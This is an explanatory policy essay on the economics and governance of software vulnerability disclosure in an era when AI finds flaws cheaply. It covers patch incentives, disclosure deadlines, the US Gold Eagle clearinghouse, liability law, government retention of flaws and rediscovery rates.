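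Customers can punish a careless supplier only if they know it was careless. Sistany points out that a software company keeps a list of flaws it has confirmed and decided to ship anyway. Buyers cannot see this list, so the product's price does not reflect it. He also expects the worst flaws to stay on the list longest, because companies tend to make the easy fixes first and leave mistakes in the product's basic design, which are often useful to attackers. He allows for exceptions, such as memory flaws in programs that open files from strangers. The X-ray flaw is one of these, since it is easy to fix and valuable to an attacker.

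Sistany proposes that companies measure the share of their confirmed flaws that they fix before each release. A company that confirms 100 flaws and fixes 60 scores 60%. If it searches less thoroughly, confirms 50 and fixes 40, its score rises to 80% even though it fixed fewer flaws. He therefore wants companies to report how they searched along with the score.

The least certain number in the worked example is the two-percentage-point drop in the chance of a breach. Sistany recalls that in 2004 the security researcher Eric Rescorla questioned whether removing one flaw does much to hinder an attacker if the software contains a great many. If the attacker would probably use another flaw instead, so that the fix lowers the chance of a breach by only half a point, the fix is worth $125,000 to society and the company is right to decline it. So the externality argument is strongest for flaws that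 attackers are already using, or that give them something they cannot easily get another way.

### Shared code and duplicate reports

Open-source code is close to what economists call a public good, because one company's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude those who don't pay. Suppose two hundred products share a free image library, and a thorough security review of it would cost $300,000 and save each product's maker $5,000. The review is worth $1 million to the makers together, but none of them would pay for it alone, and each does best if the others pay.

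Even widely used software can receive very little funding. OpenSSL, a free program that encrypts a large share of web traffic, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a serious flaw in it in 2014. The flaw, later known as Heartbleed, affected about half a million websites.

AI adds to the burden on such projects. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) splits the work of dealing with a flaw into five parts: producing a possible finding, checking it, proving that it matters, preparing a fix, and reviewing and releasing the fix. AI has made the first part very cheap. The person running the model pays for that part, while the maintainers, many of them volunteers, often do the rest.

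Suppose a company scans the image library with an AI model and sends its maintainer 100 possible flaws, of which 20 are real. If each takes three hours to check, the maintainer spends 300 hours, or 15 for every real flaw. If three companies run similar scans and send the same findings, the maintainer has 300 reports to sort through and still only 20 flaws to fix. A clearinghouse would spare the maintainer most of that sorting. But a flaw that three companies found independently should get higher priority, because an attacker could probably find it too.

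Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, document a similar problem with reporting flaws in AI systems. They surveyed 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. The forms had 4 to 20 required fields, and recipients rarely passed reports on, so a researcher whose finding affected several companies had to report it to each one. Ordinary software has older, better-established channels and shared CVE numbers, so it probably suffers less from this. The team built a single form that can send one report to several recipients. AI companies and existing coordination bodies helped build it, and no law required it.

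The claim about national priorities is harder to test. A software maker knows at best its own customers, and it ranks flaws by the harm to them and to its reputation. NotPetya entered companies through a Ukrainian accounting program that firms used to file their taxes. Few people outside Ukraine had reason to worry about that program, and it would have ranked near the bottom by worldwide sales. The Ukrainian government knew how widely firms used the program because it required them to use it.

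### How long a flaw should stay secret

Incentives also affect how quickly a software maker writes a patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator that learns of a flaw and acts in the public interest. The paper's example is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports. The coordinator chooses a protected period of *T* days, after which it publishes the flaw. The software maker knows *T* and chooses the day τ to release a patch.

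A faster patch costs the maker more. A slower one costs users more, because attackers may find the flaw on their own, and the danger jumps if publication comes before the patch. If *C* is the cost of the patch and *L* the users' expected losses, society does best when the maker minimises

*C*(τ) + *L*(τ, *T*).

But the maker bears only a fraction λ of the users' losses, through lost sales and damaged reputation, so it minimises

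*C*(τ) + λ*L*(τ, *T*).

Since λ is less than 1, the maker usually patches later than is best for society. The coordinator can correct this by shortening the protected period.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. In it, developing a patch in τ days costs $36 million divided by τ, so a 30-day patch costs $1.2 million and a 60-day patch costs $600,000. While the flaw is secret, it costs users an average of $40,000 a day, and the software's maker bears a quarter of that. After the flaw is published, it costs users $400,000 a day until a patch is ready.

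| Coordinator publishes | Maker patches | Cost of patch | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 60 | $0.6 million | $2.4 million | $3.0 million |
| On day 30 | Day 30 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| On day 10 | Day 19 | $1.9 million | $4.0 million | $5.9 million |

With no deadline, the maker takes twice as long as it should. The threat to publish on day 30 works because missing the deadline would cost the maker $100,000 a day, while the extra time would save it at most $40,000 a day. A ten-day deadline does more harm than no deadline, because meeting it would cost more than the maker is willing to pay, and attackers get nine days in which the flaw is public and unpatched. The right deadline therefore depends on how hard the flaw is to fix, which a coordinator may not know.

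Arora and colleagues add that more time does not always lead to a better patch. They also argue that the coordinator should publish sooner if some users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, for example by turning off a feature. Users who cannot do this may end up worse off.

AI changes the calculation by helping more people find a secret flaw independently. If that raises the daily cost of a secret flaw to $160,000, the best day for a patch moves from day 30 to day 15. The maker still bears only a quarter of that cost, so without a deadline it would now patch on day 30. Project Zero's shorter deadlines are consistent with this shift toward earlier patching. But the threat to publish is also weaker, because publication matters less when attackers can find the flaw anyway. In this example, the maker would miss a 15-day deadline and patch on day 19.

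Later studies support the main prediction. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that once a flaw was public, a maker that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Makers responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC had published the flaw, which suggests that a trusted coordinator has more influence than an individual researcher. Open-source projects patched faster than companies with closed code. Arora, Forman, Nandkumar and Telang (2010) found that makers patched faster when the same flaw affected other makers too.

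Publishing a flaw can also lead to more attacks. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks spiked when a software maker patched a previously secret flaw. All of this work uses data from the early 2000s, when few people had the skill to turn a patch into an attack. Software makers probably still patch faster under pressure, but the size of the effect may have changed.

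### What advocates ask of government

The most detailed recent proposal is *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, by Carol Kuntz and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It calls for the executive branch to act as a clearinghouse that ranks vulnerabilities, shares widely useful patches, and lends experts to organisations whose old or unusual systems need custom fixes. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse led by the Treasury, is already responsible for part of this work.

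CSIS also wants officials to agree on baseline security requirements with software companies and, six months later, apply them to all software that federal agencies and their contractors buy. It also proposes a new research centre, funded by the government but run independently, that would collect data on breaches, remove the victims' names and publish trends every quarter. The centre responds to the claim that no firm has a nationwide view.

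CSIS asks Congress for money for open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and for a law "requiring—or at least incentivizing" organisations to find and patch vulnerabilities. That wording covers both regulation and coordination, and an argument from externalities could support either. It shows that a utility has too little reason to act, but not whether funding or a legal duty is the better remedy.

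CSIS expects large technology companies to upgrade their own defences out of self-interest, but says that open-source projects, small businesses and operators of old industrial systems will lag because they lack money, urgency and expertise. Google's charitable arm funded the strategy, and Google staff were among those who commented on drafts. Google has an interest in the outcome because it depends heavily on open-source code that taxpayers would help to maintain under the plan, though the same is true of almost every company that uses software.

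Melissa Hathaway, who led the Obama administration's 2009 cyber policy review, calls for a national and international effort to manage patches on a large scale, with sustained investment in automated repair (article abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). She blames the present danger on decades in which the industry rushed products to market and put off fixing its mistakes. If she is right, public money for repairs would partly reward companies for past neglect.

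Pesoli and colleagues ask more of companies than of governments. They propose that a company that scans open-source code it depends on should check its findings and prepare patches before contacting the maintainer. In the example of the image library, the maintainer would then receive 20 confirmed flaws with proposed fixes instead of 100 suspected flaws. The company, which has the money, would bear the cost, but the free-rider problem would remain because every other company that uses the library would benefit from the patches without paying for them.

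### Where firms can manage without government

The largest software makers already spend heavily on security. Google paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reports of flaws in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, and Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026 alone, according to figures that Pesoli and colleagues collected. Such companies are like the firm in the example that would lose $12 million in a breach. A breach would harm others more than it would harm them, but their own losses are large enough to justify most repairs. It is unclear how quickly they will make those repairs, and whether they will keep repairing old products that no longer earn money. Firefox is open source, so whether a project has a budget matters more than whether its code is open.

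Companies have also found ways to limit the flood of reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) cites new rules at three platforms through which companies pay researchers for finding flaws. Bugcrowd changed its policies in March 2026 to deal with worthless AI-written reports, HackerOne introduced a requirement based on a researcher's record, and Cantina takes deposits for submissions. A deposit shifts some of the cost of a bad report to its sender. But these rules protect only organisations that use such a platform, and many volunteer projects do not.

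Firms can cooperate on shared code too, usually after a scare. Within weeks of Heartbleed, a group of technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Facebook pledged $3.9 million to OpenSSL and other neglected projects. In 2026 OpenAI's coalition worked on PHP and Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, without a law requiring either. PHP and OpenSSL were so widely used that a failure in either would have hurt every large technology company at once. A library used in a few hundred specialised medical products has no similar group of companies with a reason to fund its security.

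In principle, the people a flaw would harm can pay for the fix themselves. In the worked example, the company was $100,000 short. If a breach would cost each of 20 customers $1 million, the fix is worth $20,000 to each of them, and five could cover the shortfall or require the fix in their contracts. If the same $20 million loss is spread across 200,000 people at $100 each, the fix is worth only $2 to each, and nobody will collect the money from them. Private bargaining works best when a few large customers face most of the harm and know about the flaw.

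Private companies can also see part of the national picture, which weakens the claim that government has a better view of it. VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws is larger than CISA's, and big cloud companies can observe attacks on many customers at once. These companies are less likely to know which pumping station serves a hospital, or which flaws foreign intelligence services are preparing to use. Private knowledge also depends partly on public money. The US government pays for the CVE catalogue that everyone relies on, and in April 2025 that funding came within a day of running out.

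Better incentives would not speed up every repair. Sistany cites Qualys data showing that 60% to 70% of the flaws in the KEV catalog remain open after a week, however mature the organisation's security programme. Because this includes well-run organisations, it is further evidence that many lack capacity more than motivation. Removing duplicated work helps them at once by freeing staff, whereas a subsidy or a threat helps only after they have hired people or bought tools.

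The case for government help is strongest for software whose users would be badly harmed by an attack and whose owners can neither pay for repairs nor find a partner who will. Small open-source projects often fit this description. Their maintainers may care about security but have no time to check vulnerability reports. A clearinghouse that filters those reports helps them, but paying them for their time helps more.

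Hospitals differ because other companies own most of the software in their machines. The hospital in the X-ray example can isolate its server, but it cannot write the patch. A single hospital has little influence over the maker, but three hundred that use the same program could refuse to buy the next version until the company fixes this one. Health-ISAC, an industry group, already lets hospitals share warnings. A government can add pressure as a large buyer of medical equipment. If the maker has gone out of business, none of this helps, and somebody has to pay for a replacement.

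Local utilities are the least able to secure their systems alone. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many of which serve only a few hundred people, and a failure harms residents who cannot switch to another supplier. CSIS notes that moving data to large cloud providers gives small organisations some of the protection that big companies have. But a pump controller must stay on site, and fixing it may require an engineer who knows that model. A utility with one technician and no budget for such an engineer can do little with a better-ranked list of flaws.

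## The US clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities found by AI. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Its staff can sort reports, connect those who find flaws with software makers, and publicize patches, but they cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. For a utility, most of the help the US government now offers is a better-ranked list of flaws.

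### What Trump ordered

Section 2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers the defence of computer systems, and section 3 covers government access to new AI models before their release. Section 2 contains six instructions to federal officials. Two tell the military and the national security agencies to prioritise defending their own systems. Another tells CISA to issue directives to civilian agencies and to help state governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. Two more concern grants for AI tools that detect flaws, and the hiring of security specialists.

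The remaining instruction, section 2(d), gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The secretary had to consult CISA; the National Cyber Director, who advises the president; and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep people from scanning the same code twice, to find and confirm flaws itself, and to coordinate and rank repairs. AI companies and the operators of critical infrastructure take part "in voluntary collaboration", so no company has to submit a flaw, accept a report or install a patch.

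Trump's order provided no new money. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funds for the clearinghouse.

It is also not entirely clear who runs Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. But at the launch the administration did not say which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In August CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse.

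CISA also described Gold Eagle more modestly than officials had in July. At the launch, a senior White House official said a team of government and industry engineers would rank flaws and fix them. In a fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA calls Gold Eagle "a software capability" for taking in reports, confirming them and removing duplicates. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a team of engineers would help an overworked maintainer far more than a sorting tool would, and there is more public detail about the tool.

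### One report's route

If the researcher who found the X-ray flaw cannot find anyone at the company to tell, she can report it through VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, a website that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts and CISA sponsors. The institute also operates CERT/CC, the coordinator in Arora and colleagues' model. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, she can stay anonymous and still join the discussion of her case if she opens an account under a name that does not identify her.

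The next step is to check whether the flaw is new. Before Gold Eagle, CISA's analysts searched existing CVEs, old cases and publications before opening a case, according to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026). Gold Eagle automates part of this. The task is hard because forty reports of the X-ray flaw may not look alike. One might describe a crash, another a takeover of the server, and a third an unchecked number in the code. Analysts have forty cases to read if the software fails to match these reports, but matching too loosely may hide a second, separate flaw in the same part of the program.

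Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real. Analysts have usually asked the software's maker to do this, and a laboratory could assess the technical impact if necessary. With Gold Eagle, an automated check comes first, which should spare the maker many of the false alarms.

VINCE would then use automation and AI to analyse and prioritise the reports and deliver them to CERT/CC for possible coordination, Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive. The government has not published the rules for prioritising them. CISA and the institute already have a method for ranking flaws, based on whether attackers are using a flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them and how much harm it could do to the public. The X-ray flaw would rank high by those criteria because it could give an attacker control of a hospital's server.

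A CERT/CC analyst now contacts the company and opens a private discussion in VINCE between the company's engineers and the researcher. CERT/CC's policy is to publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, with exceptions in unusual cases. In the original example, the researcher gave the company 90 days, and the company took 80 to produce its patch.

When the patch is ready, the coordinators publish the details and hospitals learn that they need it. Industry groups can pass on the news. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it takes part in Gold Eagle and will relay relevant information to its members. Some organisations would benefit from an earlier warning, to isolate a server before the patch arrives. In July officials were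 still building a system to send out such details without leaks.

If the company ignores the report, CERT/CC can publish it, which puts pressure on the company but also exposes the hospitals. If a hospital ignores the patch, Gold Eagle's staff can do nothing more. CISA can set patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but not for private hospitals. If the company closed in 2015, there is nobody to contact, and the clearinghouse could only advise hospitals to isolate the server or tell them about a patch that another user had written.

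### Sorting reports when repairs are slow

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank flaws. By early December the administration had apparently published no figures for reports received, duplicates removed or patches delivered, so for now people can judge the clearinghouse only by its design. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, urged officials in August to "establish a baseline now", because otherwise nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

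The most basic objection to the clearinghouse is that it speeds up the wrong part of the work, because more reports do not produce more repairs, as the backlog model showed. Alex Stamos, the security chief of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was doing a great job and there was "no need for the government to step in". Moussouris doubted that officials could prevent duplicate scanning, since researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought it more realistic for government agencies to stop duplicating each other's scans.

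Experts disagree about how much help maintainers need with confirming flaws. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, thinks this is now the main difficulty. He argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that a maintainer can run a model as easily as an outsider can, so the scarce skill is telling which results are real. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security company Chainguard, said in August that this worry was "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at using models like Mythos Preview. Both could be right about different people, since a company that runs its own models can filter the results, but a volunteer who receives other people's results still has to read them.

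The clearinghouse could also help by telling people which flaws to fix first. Suppose software makers disclose 10,000 flaws in a month and attackers will exploit 100 of them. If Gold Eagle has the staff to follow 500 flaws and picks them at random, it will catch about 5 of the dangerous ones. If its ranking makes each dangerous flaw ten times as likely to be picked, it will catch about 50. So the clearinghouse could be useful while handling only a small share of all flaws, provided it ranks them well. The government has an advantage in ranking them because it knows more than most companies about what foreign spies and criminal gangs are trying to attack.

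Lorenc and other experts supported this kind of work most strongly. An operator that learns of a flaw also needs to know what to do about it, and Lorenc called providing that guidance "a really important role for the government". Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that he expects local governments and other small operators to gain most from this work, because they cannot find and interpret flaws themselves.

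Staffing may be the first thing to limit the clearinghouse. Moussouris said that CERT/CC could not fund enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months to be read. If reports waited that long at the clearinghouse, a finder who could have told the software's maker directly would be better off without it. CISA lost about a third of its workforce in 2025. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said that CISA now issues fewer alerts and attributed this to lower staffing and budgets.

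The administration's answer is partly automation and partly the hiring programme in Trump's order. Automation can remove duplicate reports, but it helps less when a maker disputes a report or six companies have to agree on a publication date. Stamos would rather restore the staff and industry relationships of CISA, which Congress had already set up for this purpose. Moussouris also questioned the choice of the Treasury, which has neither experience of coordinating vulnerability disclosure nor the trust that CERT/CC has built with researchers over decades. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos Preview, which is a reason to involve the Treasury but doesn't explain why it should lead on flaws in products outside finance, such as water pumps.

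*Defending Cyberspace* (2026), by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, is more pessimistic. It argues that government clearinghouses fail to deliver timely information that people can act on, and cites Automated Indicator Sharing, a CISA system for exchanging signs of attacks, such as the internet addresses that attackers use. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the volume of indicators shared through the system had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. But the comparison is imperfect, because an attacker can change addresses in an afternoon, while a confirmed flaw matters until people have installed the patch. A slow clearinghouse for flaws would therefore still have some value.

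### A store of unfixed flaws

Anyone who breaks into VINCE could find flaws that nobody has patched yet. Moussouris asks why an attacker would bother with a thousand separate projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

This happened to Mozilla, which disclosed in 2015 that an intruder had read reports of 53 severe flaws in its private bug tracker and had used at least one of them to attack Firefox users. Government systems have had incidents too. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November 2026 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, took some systems offline after a cyber incident. The incident is little evidence about the security of VINCE, which is on Carnegie Mellon's systems, but it suggests that moving the data to the Treasury would not make it safer.

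A stolen list is less useful to attackers than it once would have been if, as Valsorda argues, they can find the same flaws with their own models. It would still help them tell real flaws from false ones, which he thinks is as hard for attackers as for defenders, because the clearinghouse's staff have already confirmed the flaws and ranked them by the harm they could do.

The best protection is to keep flaws in the store for less time. If 100 confirmed flaws arrive each week and each stays for 90 days, the store holds about 1,290 at any moment. At 45 days it holds about 640. Analysts could also delete working exploits once the software's maker has reproduced the problem. A central store makes a successful theft less likely but more damaging than leaving the same information in hundreds of company inboxes and trackers, many of them with worse protection.

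### Legal protection for companies that share

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems creates a record that it knew about the flaw. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank's reports to Gold Eagle could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, the security chief of Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about what protection companies would get. He cited SolarWinds, a software company that Russian spies hacked to reach its customers. In 2023 the US securities regulator sued the company and its security chief, based partly on employees' internal messages about security weaknesses. A court dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the regulator dropped the rest in 2025.

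Congress dealt with part of this problem in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat (which the law defines to include security vulnerabilities) with the government or each other. It also limits how regulators can use what companies share with the government. But it protects only the sharing, so a company that left a flaw open for two years can still be sued over the breach that followed. The protection for sharing with the government applies mainly to channels run by the Department of Homeland Security, so lawyers may have to work out how far it covers a clearinghouse under the Treasury.

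The law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, in bills that fund the government. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend the law through 2035. Members of both parties support a long extension, and a House committee approved one unanimously. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants Congress to add a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media.

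A senior White House official probably overstated the risk in saying that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law. An independent researcher who reports the X-ray flaw through VINCE does not need that law, because CISA coordinates disclosures under a separate statute, and CERT/CC was taking reports decades before either law existed. Losing the 2015 law would have more effect on companies that share what they find in their own networks.

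The evidence that legal obstacles deter sharing is mixed. The Internet Governance Project calls these obstacles a myth. Daniel, whose members share such information every day, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law, although the uncertainty may have discouraged other organisations from starting to share. His members already had agreements and habits for sharing before the lapse, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a bank would do when first dealing with Gold Eagle. Daniel favours a medium-length renewal to give lawmakers time to update the law for AI.

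### Overlap with existing databases

The US government already pays for several services that deal with vulnerabilities, and critics have asked why it needs another. Most of these services work at different stages.

| Service | What it does | When |
|---|---|---|
| VINCE and CERT/CC | Connects finders with makers and coordinates disclosure | Before publication |
| Gold Eagle | Sorts, confirms and ranks reports, and coordinates repair | Mostly before publication |
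| CVE | Gives each disclosed flaw its own number | At publication |
| National Vulnerability Database | Adds severity scores and lists of affected products | After publication |
| KEV catalog | Lists flaws that attackers have exploited | After exploitation |

Gold Eagle depends on the CVE catalogue and the National Vulnerability Database rather than duplicating them. A hospital usually runs a scanning program that compares its installed software with published lists of affected products. NIST staff have traditionally written many of those lists, a task they call enrichment. If nobody does this for the X-ray flaw, the scanner may report that the hospital is safe, even if Gold Eagle handled the case quickly.

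NIST has been falling behind on its National Vulnerability Database for years. It now enriches only some CVEs, and by May 2026 it had reclassified 29,000 from its backlog as "Not Scheduled", according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. In August it asked the public how to modernise the database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* with four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. The security company Rapid7 wants records to state whether an AI model has shown that a flaw is exploitable and whether attackers could combine it with other flaws. It argues that common prediction scores are based on attackers' past behaviour and may not reflect what they can do with AI. These reforms may help an ordinary hospital more than the clearinghouse will, because the hospital's scanner uses the public records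 and not VINCE.

Gold Eagle overlaps more directly with private projects. In 2026 IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and Chainguard created Athena, all to coordinate the handling of software flaws. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, said it was unclear why the government needed a separate clearinghouse when it could give existing ones more resources. CISA says Gold Eagle supplements the existing ones. Lorenc hopes the various projects can agree on whom to tell about a flaw and in what order. He expects people to go first to the software's maker, and to turn to the government when a flaw needs national coordination. Gold Eagle would then receive fewer but more important reports, which would suit its small staff.

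### Flaws the government keeps

A finder may also hesitate because the government that asks for reports of unfixed flaws keeps some flaws secret so that it can spy on other countries or attack their systems. If it tells the maker about one of these flaws, everyone who installs the patch becomes safer, including the people it was spying on.

The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks described earlier show the danger of keeping vulnerabilities secret. Both used EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had reportedly kept secret for about five years. After the agency learned of the theft of the exploit, Microsoft received a warning and released a patch. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, and both attacks followed within three months.

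US officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide which software flaws to keep secret. "Equities" here means agencies' competing interests. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, an agency that finds or buys a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, technical experts discuss the case, and the Equities Review Board then decides by consensus or, if that fails, by majority vote. The board's members come from about ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Pentagon. An agency that disagrees with the decision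 can appeal to the National Security Council.

If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the maker is told, normally within seven business days. If it votes to keep the flaw secret, it reviews the decision every year. It can also choose a middle option, such as publishing advice that protects users without revealing the flaw.

The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but it is a policy, not a law, so a president can change it. It also allows exceptions, such as for flaws that an agency obtained from an ally or a commercial seller under an agreement not to disclose them. Outsiders can check very little. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its review, but did not say whether it had used them first. US intelligence officials later told Congress that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 that it had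 considered and kept in earlier years. They did not say how many it was still keeping.

The charter exempts flaws that researchers report for prompt disclosure, so the board should never vote on whether to keep the X-ray flaw secret if it arrives through VINCE. But the order also tasks Gold Eagle with finding flaws, and the NSA helped to set it up. The administration has not said whether a flaw that government staff find with an AI model goes to the maker or to the board, or which agencies can read outside reports before a patch exists. An intelligence agency that sees such a report could use the flaw for several weeks without any formal decision to keep it secret. There is no public evidence that this has happened. A published rule that reports can be used only for defence would have few drawbacks and might reassure finders, particularly foreign ones.

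### How often two parties find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how likely rediscovery is and got quite different answers.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had built or collected between 2002 and 2016. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), they found that the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public. Outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, the estimate that Lbath and colleagues cite, and less than 1% within 90 days.

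For *Taking Stock* (2017), Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in the browsers Firefox and Chrome, the phone system Android and the encryption program OpenSSL, and counted duplicate reports. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are found independently by at least two people within a year.

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart detected a rediscovery only when someone published the flaw, so they missed any intelligence agency that found it and kept it secret, and their estimate is probably too low. Herr and colleagues studied popular programs that many people were searching at once, often with similar tools and for a reward. Fewer people would rediscover a flaw that a skilled team finds in an obscure product. The flaws an intelligence agency keeps probably fall between these two cases.

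The rate matters because it helps determine whether keeping a flaw is worthwhile. Suppose an agency keeps a flaw for a year, and a hostile party that also finds it will use it to do harm *H*, which disclosure would have prevented. If *p* is the chance that a hostile party finds the flaw that year and *B* is the value of the intelligence the agency gains, keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *pH*. The last column of the table gives the size of *H*, relative to *B*, above which the agency should disclose.

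| Chance of rediscovery per year | Of 100 kept flaws, others know after 1 year | After 3 years | Disclose if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 6 | 16 | 18 times the benefit |
| 20% | 20 | 49 | 5 times the benefit |
| 50% | 50 | 88 | twice the benefit |

The 50% row is hypothetical, since nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026, but there are good reasons to expect a higher rate than in 2017. Rivals who find 5% of the flaws in a program have about a 5% chance of finding any particular flaw that the agency holds, and if AI lets them find half of the flaws, that chance rises to about half. Similar models may also find and miss the same flaws, which would raise the rate for flaws that the agency found with a model. Valsorda concludes that secrecy matters much less than it used to, because an attacker can ask a model. The attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before their public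 announcement fit this view, although nobody knows how those attackers learned of them.

However, models may keep missing flaws that depend on how several systems interact or on hardware that few people own. An agency could test its stock of undisclosed flaws against the best available models to learn which ones others are likely to find soon, and disclose those first.

### Changing what the government keeps

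In 2014 Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, published a list of questions that officials asked before keeping a flaw secret. They included how likely it was that someone else would find it, whether the government could get the intelligence another way, and whether anyone could patch the flaw. With AI, the answers to the first two now favour disclosure, because others are more likely to find the flaw and an agency that gives it up can find a replacement more easily. The question about patching is less simple. If the maker already has a backlog of a thousand flaws, it may not repair this one for months after disclosure, and attackers will be able to use the eventual patch to locate the flaw.

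*After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argued that the large number of flaws AI will soon find requires changes in how the government keeps flaws for offensive operations, and proposed replacing the present process. Daniel once ran that process, which gives the proposal some weight. Jason Healey, a cyber policy researcher, had estimated in 2016 that the government's stock of flaws numbered only in the dozens.

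The present process could hardly handle large numbers of flaws. If government models found 1,000 a month, each agency would have to consider about 50 every working day, and every disagreement would need a meeting. The board would probably have to decide by category instead. For example, it could disclose every flaw in software that hospitals and utilities depend on. Or it could let agencies keep a small fixed number of flaws and make them give one up whenever they add another, which would force them to choose the ones they value most. The drawback of such a limit is that a country that discloses most of what it finds makes its rivals' systems safer as well as its own.

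China has settled the conflict the opposite way. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, usually before they have a patch. The rules restrict publication before a fix is available and forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The 48-hour deadline doesn't apply to independent researchers, but the government encourages them to report too. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. One of the company's engineers had reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used free software component, to the component's maintainers without promptly telling the ministry.

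The ministry passes reports on to other bodies. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, traced them to an organisation under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules might partly explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The increase is circumstantial evidence, because the hackers could also have found more flaws on their own. But Chinese law gives the state a steady supply of unpatched flaws, whereas US agencies have to find them, buy them or rely on what people choose to share.

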